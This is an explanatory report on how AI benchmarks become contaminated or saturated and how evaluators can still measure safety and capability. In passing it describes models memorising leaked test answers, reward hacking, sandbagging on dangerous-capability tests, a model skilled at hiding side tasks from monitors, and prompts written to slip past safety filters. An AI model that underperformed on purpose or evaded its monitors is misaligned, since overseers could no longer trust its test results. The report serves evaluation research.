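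Hidden prompts also become outdated or leak, so an operator has to replace them. In April 2026, MLCommons changed how it manages and refreshes AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) calls for measuring the quality of each new prompt and of the whole set, including whether the set covers the hazards and is varied enough to resist overfitting. Replacing prompts limits the damage from a leak, but a new set may be easier or harder than the old one. To compare a model tested before a refresh with one tested after it, the operator should run both models on the same version.

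Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, writes its own benchmarks and keeps the items private so they stay out of training data. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, attacks succeeded on the first attempt 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This test leaves more room to measure improvement than one on which every leading model fails less than 1% of the time. But publishing every result gives developers some feedback after each release, even though they can't read the items.

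The US standards agency NIST has a broader programme, AITE, that accepts models for testing on data kept out of every model's training set. NIST's *AITE FAQ* scheduled testing to begin in summer 2026, with very few outside models and applications in the first of four phases. Developers who hand over the model itself, rather than access to it on their own servers, cannot record the test questions.

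## Public scores checked against new questions

Most public benchmarks have no holdout, because their creators released every question at once. To check a public score, researchers write similar new questions and test a model on both sets. Models often do worse on the new questions, and the cause may be contamination, adaptive overfitting or distribution shift. Distribution shift means the new questions are harder or different in kind, which would lower a model's score even if it had never been exposed to the public ones.

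A benchmark can be contaminated even if its questions never leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the types of contamination, including cases where the training data contain only the source material behind the questions and cases where a model has learned the general pattern of a test. New questions that follow the same pattern can't reveal the second kind, because the model will do well on them too.

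Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the drop from public questions to reworded versions as a sum, which applies equally to new questions:

observed drop = effect of earlier exposure + difference the model would show without exposure

A test measures only the total, so researchers need some other way to estimate the second term.

### Separating the causes

Models trained before the benchmark existed provide the most direct estimate, because nobody can have trained or tuned them on it, so any drop they show comes from distribution shift or chance. Few such models are available. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for them in a collection of 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found none for 9 of the benchmarks. A second collection of 69 models included some, but they were so much weaker than the rest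 that the sign of the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, depended on how the results were averaged.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions released before and after the end of its training data, a method that *Test of Time* (2025) calls temporal analysis. This requires dated questions whose difficulty hasn't changed over the years. Differences in difficulty or style can also distort comparisons between two parts of one benchmark when only one part was in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested contamination detectors this way on the open model OLMo 2, and none reliably separated the seen parts from the unseen ones, partly because of such differences.

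Rewording the public questions often changes their difficulty. Xiao and Cheng report that on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions. Rewording also hides much of the effect of a leak. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording, compared with questions they had not leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the original wording with the paraphrases would therefore show only about 6 of the 25 points.

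Entirely new questions avoid this problem. On GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, accuracy fell by up to 8% in some model families and hardly at all in others. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the drops could come from memorised questions or from heavy training on GSM8K-style problems. The public score is too high in either case, but removing leaked questions from the training data would fix only the memorisation.

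Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination rarely changes rankings. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. With newly generated questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. These results are reassuring for comparing models that differ widely in ability, as these did, but they are much weaker evidence about the order of the leaders on a saturated test. Contamination gave one model an advantage over others of as much as 3.5 points at the 95th percentile, which is several times the gap between those leaders.

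### New questions for TruthfulQA

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) combined several of these checks on a safety benchmark. It introduced Retro-Misconceptions, a new set of questions written to match the non-adversarial questions in TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category. It did not cover the adversarial questions, which were those a version of GPT-3 had answered wrongly, because that version was no longer available to filter new questions.

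For each new question, the researchers drew an original at random and wrote another on a similar topic with a similar sentence structure. They also imitated patterns in the original set. For example, many TruthfulQA questions begin with "What happens if", and "I have no comment" is nearly always correct when it is an option. Their guide recommends reproducing the original set's mistakes at the same rate and leaving out anything discovered after its release. They used no language models to write questions, and they revised the new set when their tools found a difference from the original.

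The final version passed four tests, each of which looked for a statistically significant difference between the sets:

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap for three models from before TruthfulQA | 1.3 ± 2.8, 1.2 ± 7.4 and 3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 53.7% | 50% |
| How often people picked the one new question out of three | 31.3% | 33.3% |
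| Similarity of questions within each set, compared with random reshuffling | p = 0.07 and 0.93 | Both above 0.05 |

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models and found scores up to 16 points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. The drop was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They concluded that developers' direct or indirect use of public test data had undeniably inflated scores.

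They also compared these drops with an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong answer in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to fill it in. Mistral 7B reproduced the exact text 15% of the time, GPT-4 12% and ChatGPT 10%, which is strong evidence that all three had seen at least some of the questions. But Mistral 7B also had the smallest drop, so memorisation may not explain why the drops differ, though three models are too few to tell.

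Retro-Misconceptions is now mainly of historical interest. Parts of it went online in January 2024, so it is a fair test only for models whose training data ends before then.

### Were the new questions equally hard?

The conclusion depends on the two sets being equally difficult, and the first test is weak evidence for that. Davinci-002, one of the older models, had a gap of 3.3 points with a margin of 8.0. Even if that margin is a full 95% interval, the true gap could be as large as 11.3 points in one direction or 4.7 in the other. If the new questions were 11.3 points harder, that would account for all of GPT-4's drop, and even 4.7 points would account for more than half of Mistral 7B's. GPT-NeoX had a smaller margin of 2.8, so its gap could be at most 4.1 points.

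Old models are also weak, so their scores are a poor measure of difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one with secondary school questions and the other with university questions. The pupil will do about equally badly on the hard part of both. To reduce this problem, they gave the old models worked examples and several guesses, which raised their scores but didn't make them as capable as GPT-4.

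The other tests could also have missed real differences. The survey's 230 trials gave 80% power only if people could pick out the new question about 42% of the time. Revising a set until it passes also makes a pass less convincing, since one version may pass by luck. The 20 drops are not independent confirmations, because all the models answered the same questions and a slightly harder new set would have lowered every score.

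An equivalence test would be a better standard than finding no significant difference, but it needs far more questions. If an old model answers half the questions correctly, showing that the new questions are at most 2 points harder takes about 7,700 questions in each set.

With fewer questions, researchers can still include the uncertainty about difficulty in the result. Opoku and Banahene do this with a control interval from questions that were never public. Older models could also provide the control. Suppose a current model's drop is between 6 and 14 points, while the control drop is between −2 and 4. Subtracting opposite ends of the two intervals gives an exposure effect of 2 to 16 points. If the control might differ from the current model by another 3 points, the range widens to −1 to 19 and includes zero. When both starting intervals have 95% coverage, the combined one has at least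 90%.

By this standard, Haimes and colleagues probably found some inflation, since their largest drops are several times the gap that GPT-NeoX allows. But their figures for individual models could be wrong by several points, so the method could not confirm a one-point difference between two models.

### Answering without the question

A closely matched set also copies the original's flaws. The older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and the wrong ones are often paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% of the answers right without the question. The rules eliminate answers that imply another option and favour the odd one out. When a language model applied them, it got about two-thirds right. A model that relied on such rules would score equally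 well on new questions with the same flaw.

Evans and colleagues replied with the two-option version and argued that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since guesses are more likely to be right when there are fewer options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 67% with five or six options and 80% with two.

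The two-option version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and it was right 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a simple formula based on six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to that paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This gap is partly to be expected in a test about misconceptions, where the truthful answer is often "no". These results show that a model could often pick the correct answer without seeing the question, but they don't prove that the tested models do this.

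Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, their formula was right only 52.2% of the time. Other shortcuts may remain. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy without the question was 93% on a cleaned version of HellaSwag, compared with 87% on the original. They prefer to remove the options, so that the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with a reference answer.

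MASK, the honesty test that compares a model's claims under pressure with its neutral answers, also uses free-form answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies pressure through prompts such as a request for a misleading press statement. A grader extracts the claim from each response. Contradicting the neutral answer counts as a lie, but giving an evasive answer does not. The automated results agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples.

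MASK, which measures how often models lie, has 1,000 public examples and 500 held out to detect overfitting, although the paper reports only the combined results. For a model that lies 30% of the time, the difference between the two parts has a standard error of 2.5 points. Comparing them therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points, which is enough to catch heavy overfitting but not smaller gaps as reliably. The ten models in the paper's main table lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases, so the test was far from saturated in 2025.

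### Safety filters on new prompts

A safety filter is a separate model that decides whether to block a request before a chatbot answers it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard had overfitted to public benchmarks and that its training data may have included them.

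The two sets of prompts differ too much for that reading to explain the whole drop. The public prompts mostly state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones resemble ordinary professional requests. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past the filters. Young had no filter from before the public datasets to use as a control, and acknowledges that the drop could reflect distribution shift.

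The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts, 10 of 145 compared with about 500 of 1,300 in the public set. A filter that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. Young's published totals allow an estimate of the scores on harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last column allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
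|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported score fell 26 points mainly because the new set had so few harmless prompts for it to let through. It blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Accounting for the different mix of prompts almost eliminates its drop, but Qwen3Guard's drop remains very large.

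Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B performed poorly despite its small drop, getting a third of the harmless prompts and half of the harmful ones wrong. It labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts as safe, so in most of its failures on them it gave no usable verdict. Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of this, because a filter that labelled prompts at random would have no drop on average.

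The unequal drops show that the filters depend to different degrees on features of the public prompts. The three best filters on public prompts finished in reverse order on the new ones. If the new prompts had only been harder for every filter, the order should have stayed roughly the same. The reversal is uncertain because there were only 145 prompts. Qwen3Guard trails Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by 13 points, or 2.3 standard errors if the results are treated as independent, but trails WildGuard by only 1.4 standard errors.

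Even a firm reversal would not show whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts or on others in the same plain style. Testing it on a third set of new prompts in that style would help separate these explanations. A lower score on this set than on the public prompts would suggest that the model had seen the public prompts in training, and a further drop on the professional-sounding prompts would measure the effect of style.

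### Safety training that overlaps with the test

Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and may do so using public prompts or close copies of them. Beyer and colleagues argue that a model tested on its training data, or on similar data, will look more robust than it is.

For each harmful request, HarmBench includes the opening of a compliant answer, which nearly always begins with "Sure, here". Automated attacks search for text that makes the model start its answer that way. Beyer and colleagues took a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability that various models assigned to an answer that began in the HarmBench style. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, even though there was no reason to refuse. Beyer and colleagues say this is probably because the models' training data contained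 similar openings.

A model that has learned to avoid this phrase will resist attacks designed to elicit it, but may still give harmful answers that begin differently. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used one harmless prompt and did not compare refusal rates on prompts from the training data with rates on new ones, so it cannot show how much leakage inflates a refusal score.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that every dataset have fixed, separate training and test sets, and that its creators regularly release new test prompts, perhaps every quarter. The separation works only if near-duplicates, which are common in AdvBench, stay in the same set. New refusal prompts also need to match the old ones in tone, since Golchin and Wetter found that refusals can depend heavily on overtly alarming wording.

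### Building a fresh test set

These cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Record what the original measures, along with its topics, sentence patterns, answer formats and errors. Start with one category, as Haimes and colleagues advise.
2. Draw original items at random and write a new item to match each one. For a refusal test, match the type of harm, the tone and the share of harmless prompts.
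3. Mix the two sets and check whether people or a trained classifier can tell them apart. Use some items to guide revisions and keep others for a final check.
4. Run models from before the benchmark on both sets, if any exist, and calculate an interval for the difference in difficulty.
5. Run the current models on both sets with the same settings and grader, and subtract the difference in difficulty from their drops.

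Careful writing alone doesn't guarantee that new questions match the public ones. People checked that GSM1k's problems resembled those in GSM8K, but when Haimes and colleagues ran their own tests on the 50 published GSM1k problems, a classifier could still tell the two sets apart slightly better than chance.

Computing is a small part of the cost. Haimes and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on about 200 experiments, at $1 to $50 per model tested. The work also took a great deal of experts' time, but they don't say what that cost. If writing, checking and revising a prompt took half an hour, 2,300 prompts would take 1,150 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person.

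Language models can reduce the work of making new questions. Namjoo and colleagues made two test sets of 131 questions each by having one model write the questions and another judge them before people checked the results. But model-written questions may differ systematically from the originals. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the answer options, scored 39% on the knowledge test MMLU but 61% on a version written entirely by a language model.

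Near the ceiling, the size of the old benchmark also limits how small a drop a fresh set of prompts can detect. If a model scores 99% on HarmBench, noise in that public score keeps the comparison from reaching 80% power for drops smaller than 1.4 points, even with unlimited new prompts.

To find out whether a new model is safer than an old one, it is usually better to run both on the new prompts and ignore the public score. Both models then get the same prompts, so the new and public sets don't have to be equally difficult. Confirming a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% takes about 800 prompts if the new model fails only where the old one does, and about 2,300 if their failures are independent. If the new model's advantage disappears in a test of that size, the developer may have overfitted to the public prompts, or the improvement may be real but limited to prompts like the public ones.

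## Dangerous-capability tests at the ceiling

Developers have used low scores on dangerous-capability tests to argue that their models are safe to release. That argument fails once models score near the maximum. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers would then have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things under close watch, which makes tests of safeguards more important than tests of ability. In control evaluations, for example, testers assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards and measure whether it succeeds.

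Most dangerous-capability tests cover one part of a harmful project, such as correcting laboratory instructions. A real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and time, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A model at the ceiling may be slightly or far above the highest level the test can measure, and even a model far above it may not be capable enough to cause serious harm.

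### Ruling out a capability

A rule-out test makes the argument from low scores precise. Before testing, the evaluator sets a threshold at the lowest success rate that would be worrying, then rules out the capability only if the whole confidence interval for the model's success rate lies below it. An evaluator who chose the threshold afterwards could always place it just above the interval.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model solves 16 of 40 tasks, or 40%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 26% to 55%, so the result doesn't rule out a true success rate of 50%. It would do so only if the model solved 13 tasks or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 30% would score that low only about 70% of the time. With 65 tasks, it would score low enough to rule out 50% about 90% of the time.

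Small tests make this standard harder to meet. With ten tasks, the model could solve at most one and still meet it, so a developer gains nothing by running fewer tasks. By contrast, a small test makes it easier to report "no significant difference" between two models.

A saturated test can't rule out that a model has crossed any given capability threshold. If a model solves all 40 tasks, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 91% to 100%. More tasks of the same difficulty would only narrow that interval, so the evaluator needs harder ones. METR (2026) ran into this problem before the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper bound.

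METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on past trends, some information from Anthropic and weaknesses it saw in testing, such as the model's choice of poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. This expert judgement is reasonable evidence, but it has no interval to compare with a threshold.

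### What Anthropic used instead of test scores

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability reached their ceiling earlier in 2026. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model beat the best human performance on every automated task in the suite. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its research scientists and engineers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

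One task was to make a kernel, a small piece of low-level code, run faster. Mythos Preview's best result was 399 times the original speed, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 252 times for Opus 4.5. The task isn't scored out of 100%, so it can still separate strong models. But Opus 4.5 beat the newer Opus 4.6, which shows that one task is a poor guide to general ability. Best results also depend partly on luck and the number of attempts.

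Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 combines tests with broader judgements:

| Area | Anthropic's conclusion | Evidence listed in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Evaluations run by people, and automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences |
| Cyber | Strongest overall abilities of any model Anthropic had released | Four test suites, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
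| AI research | Well below Anthropic's own researchers and engineers | Observed shortcomings, internal measures of research speed and outside testing by METR |
| Influence campaigns | Inconclusive | A saturated test with simulated human targets |

The influence result is inconclusive evidence of danger, and it fails as a rule-out test because a score in the range of the risk threshold gives no grounds for saying that the model lacks the ability.

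Anthropic now has a threshold for AI research that doesn't depend on a particular test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. A model meets it if AI capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the acceleration.

METR investigated this using Anthropic's internal information. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that period is a fair baseline for Anthropic's threshold, the interval is too wide to show whether progress had doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic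 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they lack most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

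Evaluators without this level of access have even less evidence. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one difficult task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people, rather than what it can do alone. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

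This design can distinguish between two models that would both pass the same task, because it records how quickly people make progress. However, it is expensive because the participants are the independent units, so taking more measurements from each person doesn't replace recruiting more people. The pilot used only one task. It also had no group working without AI, so it measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total effect of either.

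### Shortcuts in hazardous-knowledge questions

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers often use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but the wording of the options can help a model score higher than that, as it does in TruthfulQA.

The effect could be large. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU without seeing the questions. If the options in WMDP revealed as much, a model with no hazardous knowledge would also score 39%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the attempt to remove the knowledge had partly failed. A model that knew 40% of the answers would score about 63%, compared with 55% if it had to guess the rest at random.

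Evaluators can filter out the questions that models answer correctly when shown only the answer options. Scores on the filtered test will usually be lower, but the drop doesn't mean that any model has become less capable. A threshold set on the full test therefore has to be set again for the filtered one.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with obvious faults. OpenAI also tracks progress in such coding abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

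OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the scores in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

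| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it chose another name.

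The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 for being difficult.

Leaked answers raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

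OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns, to draw out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the problems or solutions, but it does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

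Later scores make exposure harder to dismiss. In June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, or about 23 failures. Even if all of these were among the 82 faulty problems, the model still passed about 59 faulty ones. A strong programmer can sometimes guess a function's name from a project's conventions, but doing so 59 times would be surprising unless the audit greatly overstated how hard the problems were.

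A score on this benchmark can therefore understate or overstate a model's capability, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Software tasks as a measure of autonomy

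Evaluators use software tasks to judge how much a model could do without human help. A system that carried out AI research by itself, or worked for days without supervision, would do much of that work by writing and running code. Software tasks are also convenient because a program can check many of the results.

This convenience makes these tasks different from most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the quality of the work as a whole. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Strong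 results on checkable software tasks can therefore overstate how well a model would work on its own.

METR summarises its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs. For a task of length t, METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The horizon has no maximum value, unlike a percentage score, but the task suite does run out. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the longest ones, its horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

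To account for related tasks, METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, refitting the curve each time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than five times the estimate because there are very few long tasks to constrain it. An evaluator could not have ruled out a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week.

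### How METR's estimates depend on the analysis

METR has repeatedly added longer tasks. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models (METR, 2026). But in May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) tested in March how much the horizons depended on choices in the analysis. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the end of the suite:

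| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Leave out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 7.2 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0% to 60% possible |

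The first row is odd because improving a model's results lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, which predicts more successes on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR suspects that the drop without public tasks mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research tasks that involve optimising a result, a type of work Opus 4.6 does well elsewhere. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the alternative analyses gave horizons inside the original interval.

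The intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR uses the average time of people who completed a task, or an estimate if nobody did. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. Such an error would still affect a rule-out test, which compares one model's horizon with a fixed threshold.

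The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

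In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but horizons are doubling about every four months, so a suite that comfortably covers today's models may be too easy within a year.

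### When a model does worse than it could

A confidence interval describes a model's performance only under the conditions of the test, so the same model might score above the interval with other instructions or tools. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold (the software around the model) changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

An error of this size can change whether an evaluator rules out a capability threshold. Suppose a model solves 10 of 40 tasks. The Wilson interval runs from 14% to 40%, so the evaluator can rule out the 50% threshold. If a better scaffold raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, the model would solve 16 tasks, and the evaluator could no longer rule out that threshold.

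One precaution is to add an allowance for weak prompting and tools. An allowance of 15 points lowers the limit for the top of the interval from 50% to 35%. To stay below that limit, the model can solve at most 8 of the 40 tasks, down from 13. The size of the allowance is a judgement, and a later scaffold may improve the score by more than 15 points.

METR tries to reduce the problem by choosing the scaffold on a small set of development tasks before running the main test, with six attempts at each task. It also checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget. People review suspected cases of reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting the scoring and so looks more capable than it is.

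Safeguards can also hide an ability. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 had a success rate of zero on offensive cyber tasks. But its filters detect dangerous requests and either block them or send them to a weaker model. The zero is evidence that the filters worked in those tests, but it is little evidence of what the underlying model could do if someone got past the filters or stole the model. A rule-out test should therefore use a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its influence test.

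A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognised a dangerous-capability test and failed tasks it could solve, its results would look the same as a weaker model's. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could fail the same tasks again.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That makes the failure to detect sandbagging somewhat less reassuring.

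## Preregistration and reporting rules, tested on the known cases

Setting a rule-out threshold in advance limits how far an evaluator can steer the result, but the evaluator still chooses the prompts, settings, grader and statistical tests. To show how much these choices can matter, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compared 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

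Preregistration limits an evaluator's freedom to choose how to analyze the results after seeing them. Before seeing any results, the evaluator records the hypotheses, sample size, analysis and decision rule, usually on a website that dates the plan. The evaluator can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

### A plan for a refusal test

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model answers fewer harmful requests than its predecessor without refusing more harmless ones. The old model fails about 2% of the harmful prompts. A short plan could look like this:

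| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new model fails fewer harmful prompts, and its over-refusal rate has not risen by 1.5 points or more |
| Prompts | An outside group draws 3,400 harmful and 1,600 harmless prompts at random from a hidden pool, with at most one from each family of related prompts |
| Answers | Each model answers each prompt once, with the settings that users will get |
| Grader | One named version with fixed instructions. Before the test, it must catch at least 90 of 100 known harmful answers. During the test, two people who don't know which model wrote an answer check every failure it reports |
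| Smallest difference that matters | A fall from 2% to 1% on harmful prompts, or a rise of 1.5 points in over-refusal |
| Planned comparisons | The two in the hypothesis. Results for single harm categories are exploratory |
| Stopping rule | Run all the prompts before looking at any results. After a technical error, try once more, then drop the prompt for both models |
| Decision rule | Claim an improvement only if the exact McNemar test favours the new model with p below 0.05 and the 90% interval for the change in over-refusal lies entirely below 1.5 points |

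These sample sizes give each test about 90% power, assuming the models fail independently on harmful prompts and disagree on 4% of harmless ones. A model that halves its failure rate and leaves over-refusal unchanged will pass both tests at least 80% of the time. If each test had only 80% power, the chance of passing both could be as low as 60%. The claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the model has to pass both tests.

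Evaluators can also plan for a test that turns out to be saturated. Vaccaro suggests registering a rule for this, such as switching to harder items if a model scores above 90% in a pilot. For a refusal test, evaluators could try a separate sample of prompts on the old model and switch to a harder pool if the model fails fewer than 1% of them.

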